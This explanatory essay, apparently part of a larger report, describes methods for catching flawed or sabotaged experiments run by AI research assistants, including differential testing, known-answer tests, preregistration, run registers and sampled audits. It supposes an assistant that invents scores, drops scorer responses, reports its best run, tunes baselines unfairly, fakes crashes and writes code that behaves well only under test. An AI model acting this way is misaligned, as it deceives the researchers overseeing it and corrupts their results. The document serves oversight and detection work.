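To test a program, someone has to know what it should output. A calculator should give 4 for 2 + 2, but nobody knows in advance what accuracy a new method should reach, since that is what the experiment measures. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues define the oracle problem as the challenge of telling a program's correct behaviour from behaviour that may be wrong. An oracle is anything that can tell them apart, such as a formula, an expert or another program.

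When researchers train a model, they usually watch whether the loss, a measure of prediction error, keeps falling. This is a weak test of whether the training software is working correctly. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which training software loaded OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b model with the rows and columns swapped in some of its weight matrices. Training began at a loss of 17.08 instead of 1.48, but the loss still fell and the run passed the checks for stable training.

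Differential testing compares the outputs of two programs that should agree, so it can be used even when nobody knows the right output. If the outputs differ, at least one of the programs is probably faulty.

### Lessons from compilers

*Differential Testing for Software* (McKeeman, 1998) describes how engineers at Digital Equipment Corporation tested compilers, which translate a programmer's code into instructions for the machine. Software generated random C programs and ran each one through several compilers, and people investigated only the cases where the results differed. Some of these were false alarms, because the C standard leaves some choices open and two correct compilers can produce different results.

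Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) avoided many such false alarms in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* by using Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs with only one correct meaning. They reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs in three years. Every compiler they tested silently produced wrong code for some valid program. For example, one version of GCC, a widely used compiler, treated 1 as greater than 255.

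With three or more compilers, the researchers could take a vote to guess which was wrong. They never saw two unrelated compilers give the same wrong output, which is more encouraging than Knight and Leveson's finding that their students made some of the same mistakes. The researchers suggest that compilers differ so much internally that they rarely share bugs. However, the test would have missed a mistake that every compiler made.

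Research code can benefit from differential testing in the same way if its description leaves few choices open. For example, two scorers can reasonably disagree about how to count an unreadable response unless the method section specifies it.

### One scorer against another

In the running example, the lab would save the new method's 1,000 responses and run both scorers on them. The original scorer gives 84.2%, and a sound second scorer gives 80%. Because both score the same responses, random variation between training runs can't cause a difference, so even a single disagreement needs an explanation. This makes the test far more sensitive than repeating the experiment, where the lab has to allow for a couple of points of chance variation.

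The lab should compare the marks for each response as well as the totals. If a scorer wrongly accepts 20 answers and wrongly rejects 20 others, the accuracy it reports will still be correct, but a second scorer that marks those answers correctly will disagree with it on all 40. In the running example, a list of disagreements would contain only the 50 unreadable responses, so the lab could quickly find the faulty line.

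Scoring programs that no one has sabotaged can also disagree widely. In 2023, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, compared three programs for scoring models on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. The model LLaMA 65B scored about 64% on two of them and 49% on the third, which judged the model by the full text of each option instead of its letter. Because an ordinary difference in scoring method can shift a result by 15 points, a disagreement alone is not evidence of sabotage.

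The second program can also be an earlier version of the first. *Perception and Practices of Differential Testing* (Gulzar, Zhu and Han) describes this practice at Google, where engineers run the same input through two versions of a program. A lab could do this whenever an assistant changes the scorer. If the old version marked unreadable responses wrong, the comparison would show 50 marks disappearing, even if the assistant had described the change as a minor repair.

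Differential testing of the scorer is less effective against the other flaws. It exposes an invented score of 84% if the saved responses are genuine, because both scorers will give 80%. But it doesn't reveal that the assistant reported the best of twenty runs, because both scorers will give 83.7% for that run. It also misses the unequal tuning of the two methods, because both scorers will give 80% for one method and 76% for the other.

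### The same model in two libraries

A trained model should give nearly the same answers whichever software library runs it. *Machine Learning Testing* (2019) describes CRADLE as the first tool to use this fact to find and locate bugs in such libraries. CRADLE ran 30 trained models through three libraries and found 104 distinct inconsistencies and 12 bugs. Audee, a later tool built on the same idea, found 26 previously unknown bugs, but *A Review on Oracle Issues in Machine Learning* (2021) notes that a person still has to judge what each discrepancy means. *Muffin* (2022) points out that CRADLE and another successor, LEMON, test only models that are already trained, so they would miss a fault in training.

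Labs often have a slow, simple library and a fast, complicated one, and can use the slow one as a reference for checking the fast one. *Ekka* (Gu, Zhang et al., 2026) describes a case in which two libraries ran the same model on a question about the cost of a food order. The slower library, Hugging Face, gave the correct total of $29. The faster one, vLLM, priced each item correctly but added the prices up wrongly and answered $100. The fault was in how vLLM limited the text that parts of the model could look back at, and it cut the score of Google's Gemma 3 model on one benchmark by nearly 30%. Developers spent months on wrong explanations before they found it.

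A fault like this could decide a comparison between methods if it affected only one of them. If only the baseline ran on the faulty library, a reviewer could read the scorer and the training code without finding anything wrong.

Gu and colleagues' tool, Ekka, compares the model's internal values as well as its answers, and looks for the first component where the two libraries diverge. It identified the cause of 80% of the known errors in their test on its first attempt, and helped diagnose four new ones. These figures apply to problems someone has already noticed, so they don't measure how often the tool would detect an unnoticed one.

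Running the same code on two kinds of hardware, such as a CPU and a GPU, is a much weaker check, because the two runs share most of their logic and usually repeat the same mistake. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports 31 bugs in the PyTorch library that gave no error message. Comparing CPU and GPU results would have missed 30 of them, and about three quarters had existed for more than three years. The researchers found the bugs by having a language model study old bug reports and write tests for similar functions.

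### Catching silent errors during training

The largest models do not fit on one graphics processor, so developers split the work across many, and errors can occur when the processors exchange results. A small version of the model, trained on a single processor, can serve as the reference. Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2025) built *TTrace*, which makes this comparison layer by layer after one training step. It detected all 11 known bugs they had reproduced in Nvidia's training software and found three new ones. One of the known bugs changed the loss by 3% only after 4,000 training steps, which took 6 hours and 40 minutes, while TTrace detected it in 54 seconds.

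If there is no second program to compare against, a tool can check a run against rules instead. *Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) presents TrainCheck, which infers rules from example programs believed to be sound. One rule is that copies of the same layer on different processors must contain the same numbers. In 2022, a bug broke this rule during the training of BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model. The copies drifted apart for 10 days before anyone noticed, because the loss and accuracy looked normal.

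The researchers reproduced 20 real errors, and TrainCheck detected 18 of them within one training step. Tools that monitored measures such as loss and accuracy detected two. With five or six example programs to work from, TrainCheck had a false-positive rate below 2% on programs without known bugs. It does not check for poor choices of settings, so it would not detect the unequal tuning.

Wen and colleagues' system, Plumbline, covers more of the process, from the preparation of the training text to the finished model. Amazon used it in September and October 2026 to check five models in three training frameworks. It found 61 problems, 32 of them silent. Checks that compared one part of the process with a trusted reference were the first to find 29 of the silent problems. Checks on whole training runs were the first to find only one, and at least 16 of the silent problems were in runs that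 passed those checks.

One of these problems affected GLM-5.3-Flash. The software left the end-of-reply marker out of the training targets, so the model was not trained to stop. The arithmetic was correct, and the loss fell as usual. Comparing the prepared text with the developer's official format revealed the omission before training began.

In *Cross-Stack Validation of Language-Model Training*, Tran and Dang (2026) trained a small language model on 168,574 medical questions and answers, once with PyTorch and once with separate software called numbat. Comparing the two exposed 17 faults. The most damaging fault put the training text in a layout that the model had not learned. It changed the loss by 0.15, about 500 times as much as the arithmetic faults did.

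They recommend two quick checks before any training. The first is to run the untrained model through both programs, which should give the same loss. Their two losses agreed to six decimal places. The second is to compare the exact text that each program feeds to the model for a handful of examples.

All these tools were used to find honest errors, and several of the detection rates come from bugs that someone had already found by other means. The rates therefore don't show what share of deliberate flaws a lab would catch. But a tool that compares numbers works the same way whatever caused them to differ, so a deliberate flaw with the same effect as one of these bugs should be just as easy to detect.

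### How close is close enough?

Two correct programs rarely agree exactly, because computers round numbers. In bfloat16, a compact number format common in training, no value exists between 256 and 258, so 256 + 1 rounds to 256. A program that adds 1 to 256 twice therefore gets 256, while a program that adds the two 1s together first gets 258.

Testers therefore have to allow some difference, and a flaw smaller than that allowance will pass. McKeeman, for example, had the test programs print only a few significant digits so that rounding differences would not cause alarms. An error in the later digits would not have shown.

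How much difference to allow depends on how much rounding can make the results differ. To estimate this, Jiang, Fu and colleagues run the reference program twice, the second time with tiny random changes to its input. Wen and colleagues measure the noise by repeating the same run and by running the reference at lower precision. They then compare the gradient, which determines how a training step adjusts the model, with the gradient from the reference. The check fails if the relative error is more than four times the larger of the two noise measurements.

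Suppose the noise is 0.5%, so the limit is 2%.

| What is wrong with the gradient | Relative error | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, only rounding | Up to about 1.7% | Pass |
| Eight times too large | 700% | Fail |
| 1.5% too small | About 1.6%, including noise | Pass |

The first row uses the largest error that Wen and colleagues saw in runs with no known defect, 3.44 times the noise. The second is a real bug in the training of DeepSeek-V4-Flash that affected one small group of the model's parameters, and the third is invented. The smallest error among known defects that failed the check was 4.35 times the noise, so the limit separated these defects from the clean runs by a fairly narrow margin. The 4.35 figure excludes any defect whose error was small enough to pass.

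A small flaw may be easier to detect over many steps. If the rounding errors are independent, averaging over 100 steps reduces them from 0.5% to 0.05%, while the effect of a flaw that shrinks the gradient by 1.5% at every step remains 1.5%. The lab should therefore check whether the differences are mostly in one direction, even if each one is within the limit.

Tran and Dang checked whether one program's losses were consistently lower than the other's. Across 42 comparisons, the losses differed by an average of 0.134%, and the difference changed sign 12 times, which they took as evidence that neither program was biased. But independent random differences would have changed sign about 20 times, and numbat's loss was lower by 0.078% on average. Successive measurements from one training run are related, so these results don't establish a fault. Tran and Dang used only one random seed and could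 not say how much two runs of the same program would normally differ.

Lu, Miao and colleagues (2025) built TrainVerify, which proves mathematically that a plan for splitting training across processors is equivalent to the original model, so the check needs no allowance for rounding. The proof rules out one source of error, but it does not cover how the lab chose the data or scored the answers.

### The half-second that exposed a backdoor

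An unexplained difference can expose a deliberate change even when nobody is looking for one, as happened with the XZ Utils backdoor. In March 2024, Andres Freund was measuring the speed of a database and needed his computer to be otherwise idle. He noticed that login attempts were using a surprising amount of processing power, even though they failed immediately because the usernames were wrong. An attempt took 0.8 seconds when it should have taken about 0.3.

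Freund traced the extra time to a part of XZ Utils. He also remembered odd warnings that a memory-checking tool had given a few weeks earlier, after he updated his software. These clues led him to the backdoor. The logins still gave the correct result, so a test that compared only their outcomes would have passed.

His discovery depended on luck as well as persistence, and most slow programs are slow because of accidental faults. In one of Tran and Dang's training runs, each update became about seven times slower while the losses stayed the same, because of how the computer managed its memory. Still, recording an experiment's normal running time and memory use takes little effort. If an assistant's change makes evaluation much slower or faster for only one method, someone should find out why.

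### Tests with a known answer

Metamorphic tests need only one program. They change its input in a way whose effect on the output is known in advance. In machine learning, testers often change the training data, retrain the model and check whether its output changes as expected. The tests can also be much simpler, as with the faulty scorer. Of the new method's 200 failures, 50 are unreadable and 150 are readable but wrong.

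| Change | Sound scorer | Faulty scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the order of the questions | Stays at 80% | Stays at 84.2% |
| Replace the 150 readable wrong answers with blanks | Stays at 80% | Rises to 100% |
| Shuffle the answer key, with four options per question | Falls to about 24% | Falls to about 25% |

The first test can't expose the flaw, because the scorer drops the same 50 responses in any order. The second makes the flaw obvious. In the third, both scorers are close to chance, and random variation would hide the difference between them. A test is useful only if the flaw would make it fail, so a lab needs several tests that cover different parts of the experiment.

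Shuffled labels are better at exposing data leakage. If a researcher randomly reassigns the correct answers in the training set, a model trained from scratch has nothing to learn, and its accuracy on the real test set should fall to chance. With four equally common options and 1,000 test questions, accuracy should be between about 22% and 28% in 95% of experiments. A score of 40% would suggest that the test answers were reaching the model some other way. This check is less suitable for a language model that has already learned the subject, because it may answer correctly despite the shuffled labels.

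Researchers can also plant an effect in synthetic data and check whether the analysis recovers it. For example, they could generate 1,000 data points in which the outcome rises by 2 for every unit of some input, plus random noise. If the input and the noise both have a standard deviation of 1, a sound regression should estimate a slope between about 1.94 and 2.06 in 95% of attempts. An estimate of 1.5 would show that some step between the raw data and the result was wrong, such as one that deletes certain rows.

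Plumbline checks training software with tests whose correct results are known in advance. It runs one training step with the learning rate set to zero, which should leave the model unchanged, and checks that the exported model is identical to the original. Before loading a model, it fills every parameter with an invalid value, so any parameter the software fails to load is easy to spot.

A known-answer test can even expose the unequal tuning. The lab enters the baseline twice, once under its own name and once as the "new method", and runs the whole experiment, including the tuning. The two copies should get about the same score. But the copy labeled "new method" gets twenty tuning runs and scores 80%, while the other gets one run and scores 76%. Because both copies are the same method, repeating the test over several seeds would show that the procedure creates the gap.

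### Who writes the tests

If the same assistant writes the scorer and its tests, the tests may share the scorer's flaw and pass anyway. The assistant could misunderstand the method section in the same way both times, or run the faulty scorer on a sample and record its output, 84.2%, as the expected answer. A dishonest assistant could also choose a tolerance wide enough for the faulty scorer to pass.

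A second scorer from the same model has a similar problem, so an established public scorer would be better. If none fits, someone else can write one. Scorers are usually short programs, so this takes much less work than reimplementing the whole experiment.

Wen and colleagues let an AI agent operate Plumbline but limit its control over the outcome. The agent chooses which checks to run, with a person's approval, but each version of the system has fixed rules for passing. The trusted reference must not come from the code under test. A comparison that can't be completed counts as inconclusive, not as a pass. A second agent reconstructs each finding from the original records before a person confirms it.

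Where a tolerance might hide a fault, Plumbline also plants a fault in a copy of the input, and the check passes only if it detects that fault. A lab could test its own checks the same way by having someone other than the assistant add a scorer that drops responses. If every check still passes, the lab learns its checks are inadequate before relying on them.

An assistant that can read the tests could still write code that recognises them and behaves correctly only then. Keeping some tests private makes this harder, as does mixing synthetic responses with real ones. Comparing two scorers is harder to evade because the lab can run both on the actual responses behind the published result, as long as it saved them where the assistant could not change them.

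## Would preregistration catch sabotage?

Preregistration can expose a score picked from many runs, or an unfair comparison if the plan itself was fair. It will usually miss a coding flaw such as the dropped responses, because a faulty scorer can run exactly as planned. A plan also achieves little unless someone compares it with the finished paper, and journals rarely do.

### What researchers record, and when

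A preregistered plan covers a study's hypotheses, measures, sample size, rules for excluding data and statistical tests. Researchers upload it to a registry, which dates it and keeps a permanent record. *Practical routes to preregistration* (Binney, Smith and colleagues, 2025) recommends doing this before the study begins, and certainly before anyone analyses the data. Researchers can depart from the plan but should report each change and the reason for it.

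A plan matters because most studies produce several results to choose from. Suppose a treatment has no effect and a team measures ten independent outcomes. The chance that at least one will be statistically significant at the 5% level is about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰). If the team named its main outcome in advance, readers can discount a lucky result on any other.

Registries do not judge whether a plan is good. One of them, AsPredicted, also lets researchers keep a plan private indefinitely, so a dishonest researcher could file several plans and reveal only the one that fits the results.

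A registered report is stricter. The researchers submit their introduction and methods to a journal before they have any results, and reviewers examine the plan and can ask for changes. If the journal accepts the plan, it commits to publishing the finished paper whatever the results, as long as the researchers follow the agreed methods. The researchers therefore do not need a positive result to get published. They can add unplanned analyses but cannot rest their main conclusions on them.

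### Fewer positive results

*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 standard papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the standard papers.

Unpublished studies may explain much of this gap, because journals accept registered reports before the results exist, whereas researchers often don't publish standard studies with negative results. Registered reports may also test different kinds of hypothesis, since many repeat earlier studies and researchers may choose the format for claims they doubt. Van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Preregistration in practice* that Scheel's team counted partly positive results as positive, which may also have raised the figure for standard papers.

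Van den Akker and colleagues compared 193 preregistered psychology studies, excluding registered reports, with 193 similar studies that were not preregistered. The share of positive results was almost the same, at 69% and 68%. The preregistered studies had larger samples, which make real effects easier to detect and so could have hidden a drop in false positives, but accounting for sample size did not change the result. An earlier comparison by Schäfer and Schwarz, which included registered reports, found positive results in 64% of preregistered studies and 79% of the others.

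Parapsychology is an unusual test case because most scientists believe its effects, such as extrasensory perception, do not exist. If they are right, about 5% of tests should be significant by chance. *Registered reports*, an analysis of 60 parapsychology papers, found that 8.4% of tests in registered reports were significant, compared with 28.4% in the other papers. Differences in topic did not explain the gap.

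The best-known evidence from medicine is in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015), which examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 later trials (8%). Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication, but none of the earlier ones.

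Unpublished trials are an unlikely explanation, because researchers publish nearly all of the institute's large trials. Kaplan and Irvin also found that 12 of the 25 later trials showed a significant benefit on some other heart-related measure. If the researchers had been able to choose their main outcome afterwards, they might have reported success in almost half of these trials.

But much else changed around 2000. Ordinary heart care improved, which made it harder for a new treatment to show a benefit, and the institute took a larger part in designing trials. Kaplan and Irvin do not claim that registration caused the fall. Judging by when they were first funded, 18 of the 25 later trials on their list also began before 2000, the year the public registry ClinicalTrials.gov opened. Researchers could have registered those trials before seeing the results, but probably not before starting.

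These comparisons are stronger evidence for having outsiders review a plan than for just filing one. They also measure how honest and careless researchers behave, so they cannot show how often a plan would expose a saboteur.

### Departures from the plan

Many authors depart from their preregistered plans, often without saying so. In 2021, Aline Claesen and colleagues examined 27 studies that had received a preregistration badge from the journal *Psychological Science*. Only two had followed their plans completely. Of the other 25, one disclosed every departure and nine disclosed none.

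Ben Goldacre and colleagues did the same for 67 trials in five leading medical journals. On average, each trial's authors had added about five outcomes without declaring them as new. The team sent the journals correction letters about 58 of the trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters.

A departure from the plan can be sensible, such as when researchers discover that a measuring device was broken. Rubin (2025) objects that some sensible departures still raise the false-positive rate by an unknown amount, because the researchers chose them after seeing the data. Declaring the change does not remove this problem. *Preregistration has a socio-epistemological and a logical rationale* (2026) emphasises instead that other researchers can see and criticise decisions that might have introduced bias. That visibility is enough for a lab looking for sabotage, since an unexplained change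 gives an investigator a place to start.

### A retraction over missing plans

In November 2023, John Protzko and colleagues published a paper in *Nature Human Behaviour* on how often new findings in social psychology hold up when other labs repeat the experiments. Their replications produced the expected significant result in 86% of attempts. They credited this rate to practices such as large samples and preregistration, and said they had preregistered all their analyses. One of them headed the Center for Open Science, a leading promoter of preregistration.

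The linked documents did not support the statement. The computer scientist Jessica Hullman (2023) reported in *of course its preregistered just give me a sec* that she found two analysis plans. One described an analysis that the authors had moved to the appendix, and the other described exploratory work that did not appear in the paper. Neither seemed to cover the main analysis. The notebooks containing that analysis and its results dated from about a year after the second plan.

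*Claims about scientific rigour require rigour* (Bak-Coleman and Devezer, 2024) showed that the project had begun as a test of whether an effect shrinks merely because scientists study it. The data did not support that idea, and the project's researchers put most of those results in the supplement.

The journal retracted the paper in September 2024 after an investigation of more than seven months. Hullman, a reviewer in the investigation, quotes the retraction notice in *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…* (2024). The reasons listed include the missing preregistration and a choice of outcome measures made "with knowledge of the data". In *Science paper about importance of scientific rigor retracted*, Hill (2024) reports that the authors said they were embarrassed by their "elementary errors". One critic rejected the idea that it was just an embarrassing mistake. The documents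 could show that the plan and the paper did not match, but not why they differed.

Anyone could have opened those links before publication. Binney and colleagues note that few if any journals require editors or reviewers to check a plan, even when the journal awards a badge for having one. The dated documents were still essential, because they let the critics who read them show that the question had changed.

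### Preregistration in machine learning

At NeurIPS workshops in 2020 and 2021, reviewers accepted papers before the authors ran the experiments, as in a registered report. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) proposes a lighter method that needs no reviewers. Researchers fill in one form before training and another before testing, and could save both with the project's code.

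The first form records the research question, data, metric and baselines. The second records the final model, its settings and random seeds, the computing budget, any earlier use of the test data and any changes since the first form.

Hofman and colleagues illustrate the need for this with a project on predicting how widely people will share a social media post. A model that predicted only whether a post would get at least ten re-posts was right nearly 100% of the time, mainly because few posts reach ten. A model that predicted the number of re-posts explained only about 35% of the variation. A researcher who tried both could publish only the first, and every number in the paper would be correct.

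The researchers also watched six doctoral students use the forms while building a model to predict depression in teenagers. Several students had to be reminded to commit to one approach, and the researchers thought some would otherwise have tried two and kept the better one. During training, one student came to prefer a different way of filling in missing answers but stuck to the recorded method. When asked what they would do after a disappointing test score, three of the six described going back to the test data, which could make later scores misleading. The trial had no control group, so it cannot show how much the forms improved the results.

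One student worried that a fixed plan would limit creativity, and another worried that the best metric may become clear only after the model is built. This is a serious objection in machine learning, where engineers may try hundreds of variants without knowing which will work. Binney and colleagues agree that preregistration may not suit open-ended exploration.

A lab can avoid the problem by fixing only the final comparison in advance. The assistant may first try any number of variants on the training and validation sets. The lab then freezes the method and settings and runs the comparison once, with new seeds and test questions that nobody has used.

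In the best-of-twenty example, the lucky 3.7-point gap would probably not recur in the frozen comparison. With five new runs of each method, the standard error of the difference is about 1.3 points, so chance would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time. If the lab finds a bug after the frozen comparison, it can fix the code, repeat the comparison on fresh questions, and keep both records.

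Fixing a final test in advance doesn't have to make research less creative. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers rated registered reports and standard papers on similar topics. They judged the registered reports more rigorous and found no difference in novelty or creativity. The papers came from psychology and neuroscience, where researchers do less trial and error than in machine learning.

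### A frozen plan for an AI assistant

Two of Hofman's students pointed out that a researcher could register a plan and then quietly ignore it. One suggested logging and dating each step of data preparation and training. Keeping such a log is easier when an assistant does the work, because everything it runs can go through the lab's own computers.

The lab would keep the plan in a file that the assistant can read but not edit. The software that launches the experiments would record every run, including its settings, seed and score, in a run register. A short program would then compare the register and the paper with the plan.

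| Item | Frozen plan | What the program checks |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | The new method is more accurate than the baseline | The paper's main comparison uses these two methods |
| Metric | Accuracy over 1,000 test questions | Both methods used the approved scorer |
| Tuning | Twenty runs for each method | The number of tuning runs in the register |
| Exclusions | None | Both methods received all 1,000 questions |
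| Final runs | Five named seeds for each method, averaged | The seeds in the register and the average in the paper |

This would expose the unequal tuning immediately, because the register would contain twenty tuning runs for the new method and one for the baseline. But if the plan gave the baseline only one run, the register would match the plan and the program wouldn't flag anything, so a person has to set or review the tuning budget.

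The register would also expose selective reporting. If the plan allowed five final runs and the assistant did twenty, the register would contain all twenty. When The AI Scientist v2 chose what to report by looking at test scores, a register would have revealed the studies it rejected. The program would also catch an invented average, because it can recalculate the average from the recorded scores.

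The plan also needs a rule for failed runs. Suppose an assistant stops every run that is heading for a below-average score, records it as a crash and starts another with a new seed. If scores normally average 80% with a standard deviation of two points, the surviving runs would average about 81.6%. The assistant would need about ten launches to get five results, so the register would show unusually many crashes. The lab could require the assistant to restart a crashed run with the same seed, and could check its computing bill against the register to look for unregistered runs.

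None of these checks would catch the dropped responses, because both methods receive 1,000 questions and use the approved scorer. Freezing the scorer only preserves the flaw. The lab could add a rule that the scorer must output 1,000 marks for each method, but someone would have to think of that rule in advance.

During exploration, a standing instruction such as Breunig's rule of changing one variable at a time can keep experiments interpretable. The lab can use the register to check whether the assistant followed the instruction.

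### Who writes the plan

Many researchers will ask the assistant to draft the plan, which gives a sabotaging assistant a chance to build in the flaw. It could specify too little tuning for the baseline, choose a benchmark that suits the new method, or define the metric so vaguely that it can decide later what counts. If a plan leaves three yes-or-no choices open, the assistant can pick from eight versions of the experiment. Vagueness alone is weak evidence of sabotage, though, because several of Hofman's students left choices open without meaning to.

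An assistant could also run the experiment first and then write a plan to fit the result. Registered reports face a similar problem when the data already exist. Binney and colleagues describe a six-level scale that runs from data that do not yet exist to data whose key variables the authors have already seen. Test sets usually exist before a machine-learning experiment starts, but a lab can reach the second-best level by keeping the test questions and answers where the assistant cannot access them. Before approving the plan, someone should also search the register for earlier runs of the same comparison.

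A person should choose the metric, the baselines, the tuning budget and the number of runs, because these are most likely to decide which method wins. The assistant can draft the rest of the plan. Before freezing the plan, the lab can check it for unfair tuning by entering the baseline under both methods' names, as in the known-answer test described earlier.

Free exploration still gives the assistant an advantage, because it may have found which choices favour the new method before it drafts the plan. Whoever approves the plan should also see the exploratory runs. If the baseline reached 80% in several of them but the plan fixes settings that gave it 76%, the reviewer can ask why before the final comparison begins.

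## How well do the checks work together, and what do they cost?

Several checks used together can miss far fewer flaws than any one of them, but only if they miss different flaws. Many automated checks now cost between a few cents and a few tens of dollars per attempt. The staff time spent investigating alarms often costs more, and most alarms will be false if sabotage is rare.

### Combining three checks

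Suppose three checks have recalls of 50%, 60% and 40%. Out of 100 flaws, the first check finds 50. The second finds 60% of the remaining 50, which leaves 20. The third finds 40% of those, so the three checks together miss 12% of flaws (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.6).

This assumes the checks are independent, meaning a flaw that one check misses is no harder than usual for the others to catch. If the two weaker checks find only flaws that the best one also finds, 40% of flaws get through.

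Checks that specialise in different kinds of flaw can together catch more than independent checks. In the running example, a rerun exposes the invented score, a second scorer exposes the dropped responses, and a plan that specified twenty tuning runs for each method exposes the unequal tuning. None of these checks catches all three flaws alone. A lab should therefore choose checks for the kinds of flaw they catch as well as for their average recall.

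*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) provides data on how much human and AI review overlap, from 1,000 bugs in public software projects. Human reviewers had caught half of these bugs before merging the code and missed the other half, which were found later. The best AI reviewer, which used Claude Opus 5, found 79.6% of the bugs that people had caught but only 64.2% of those they had missed.

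Together, the people and the AI reviewer caught 82.1% of the bugs. They would have caught about 86% if their misses had been independent, but they tended to miss the same bugs. The true combined rate is probably lower than 82.1%, because the test could not include bugs that nobody has ever found. AI reviewers' performance also fell by up to 25.5% on a large company's private code, where fewer bugs were visible in the changed lines alone. A lab's own research code may have the same problem.

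Using a second AI model can reduce the overlap. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude had written. Two separate reviews by the same Claude model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by another company's model found 56.7%. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from adding a better reviewer rather than a different one.

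Human reviewers may also be becoming less independent. *Twice-Told Critiques* (2026) found that reviews of the same scientific paper now overlap more in both content and wording. The comparison doesn't establish that language models caused this, but two reviewers who ask the same model for help could easily raise the same objections.

Models that share a mistake may also be confident in it. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found this with GPT and Claude models in a small exploratory test on 46 difficult science questions.

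### Checking a sample of projects

A lab that doesn't have the resources to check every project deeply can check a random sample. If it checks a share *f* of its projects with recall *r*, it catches each flawed project with probability *fr*. The probability of catching at least one of *k* flawed projects is 1 − (1 − *fr*)^*k*.

Suppose the lab checks 20% of its projects with a recall of 50%, so *fr* is 0.1. If only one project is flawed, the lab has a 10% chance of catching it. If ten are flawed, it has a 65% chance of catching at least one (1 − 0.9¹⁰), and if 22 are flawed, the chance is about 90%.

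Sampling therefore works much better against a habit than against a single decisive act. If an assistant drops responses in project after project, the lab has many chances to notice, and one discovery lets it search the rest of its work for the same flaw. If the assistant tampers only with the experiment that decides which model a company releases, the lab has one chance to notice. Doubling the sample would raise the probability of catching that flaw from 10% to 20%. Checking every decisive result would raise it to 50% with one such check, or 88% with the three independent checks above.

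The 65% figure also assumes that the check has an independent 50% chance of success with each flawed project it examines. But an assistant may habitually repeat the same flaw. Suppose the check always catches half of the kinds of flaw an assistant might repeat and never catches the other half. Its average recall is still 50%, but its chance of exposing the assistant within ten flawed projects falls to about 45% (0.5 × (1 − 0.8¹⁰)). A lab can reduce this problem by using different checks on different projects. It should also choose which projects to check after the work is finished, so that the assistant can't behave well only when it expects a check.

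### Responding to an alarm

Suppose an assistant sabotages 10 of 1,000 projects. A check with 80% recall and a 10% false-positive rate flags 8 of the sabotaged projects and 99 of the other 990, so only about 7% of its 107 alarms involve sabotage.

Adding checks can make this worse. If a lab investigates whenever any of three independent checks raises an alarm, and each has a 10% false-positive rate, it will investigate 27% of its sound projects (1 − 0.9³). If it instead requires two checks like the one above to agree, about 39% of its alarms will be real, but recall will fall from 80% to 64%.

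Many alarms that don't involve sabotage are still useful, because the check also finds honest errors. Suppose 200 of the 990 other projects contain an honest error and the check finds 160 of them. It also flags 79 of the 790 sound projects. With the 8 sabotaged projects it catches, that makes 247 alarms. Only 3% of them involve sabotage, but 68% lead to a flaw that someone should fix.

The lab should therefore start by fixing the flaw and take stronger measures only as the evidence grows.

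| What the lab knows | What it does |
|---|---|
| A check has raised an alarm | Saves the files and logs, and stops relying on the result until someone has looked into it |
| The flaw is real | Has a person or a different model repair it, then reruns the experiment |
| The repair changes the conclusion | Corrects anything that relied on the result, and searches the assistant's other work for the same flaw |
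| The flaw recurs, or the log shows that the assistant concealed it | Stops the assistant from working on evaluation code, repeats the task under different conditions, and informs the model's developer |

The first three steps don't require anyone to prove intent. If a lab waited for that proof, other projects could go on using a false result for months. Starting with a repair also limits the harm from a false alarm, because the lab will only have paused one result while someone examined it.

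### Measuring the checkers

A lab can measure how well its checks work by regularly running them on copies of finished experiments, some with planted errors and some sound. It must keep all the copies separate from its real work.

The planted errors should include subtle ones, because a lab that planted only obvious errors would overestimate how well it is protected. In the test by Zubeldia and colleagues, the three strongest AI reviewers found between 57% and 73% of the subtlest errors, and almost every reviewer did better as the errors became more blatant.

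It also needs enough different errors. If the checks find 30 of 50 planted errors, the estimated recall is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 46% to 72%. Testing the same few errors repeatedly helps less than it seems to. Kwon (2026), in *We Fixed the Scorer First*, ran different versions of an AI code-review system on eight cases, three times each. One version found the planted defect in 22 of 24 attempts and another in 14. The difference was statistically significant if all 24 attempts counted as separate cases (p = 0.017), but not after Kwon accounted for the repeats (p = 0.0625).

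Two reviewers can use the overlap between their findings to estimate how many natural errors remain in a project, which planted errors don't show. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by marking the animals in one catch and counting how many of them appear in a second. Suppose the first reviewer finds 20 real errors and the second finds 15, with 10 in common. The second reviewer found half of the first's 20, so their recall seems to be about 50%, and their 15 errors should be about half of a total of 30. Together the reviewers found 25 different errors, so about five should remain.

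Correlated failure makes this estimate too low. Suppose the project has 50 flaws, of which 20 are too well hidden for either reviewer to find. One reviewer finds 20 of the remaining 30 and the other finds 15, with 10 in common, so they still estimate a total of 30. They believe five flaws remain undiscovered, but the true number is 25.

Figures from Bianchi and colleagues show how far the overlap method could underestimate the number of mistakes. Their AI checker and human researchers each judged which of 263 confirmed mistakes were substantive. The checker chose 76 and the researchers chose 86, with 62 in common, so together they identified 100. The overlap method would estimate a total of about 105 (76 × 86 ÷ 62). But both were judging a list that the checker had produced, and the checker had missed 40% of the planted errors. If it missed substantive natural mistakes at the same rate, the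 true total would be about 167 (100 ÷ 0.6).

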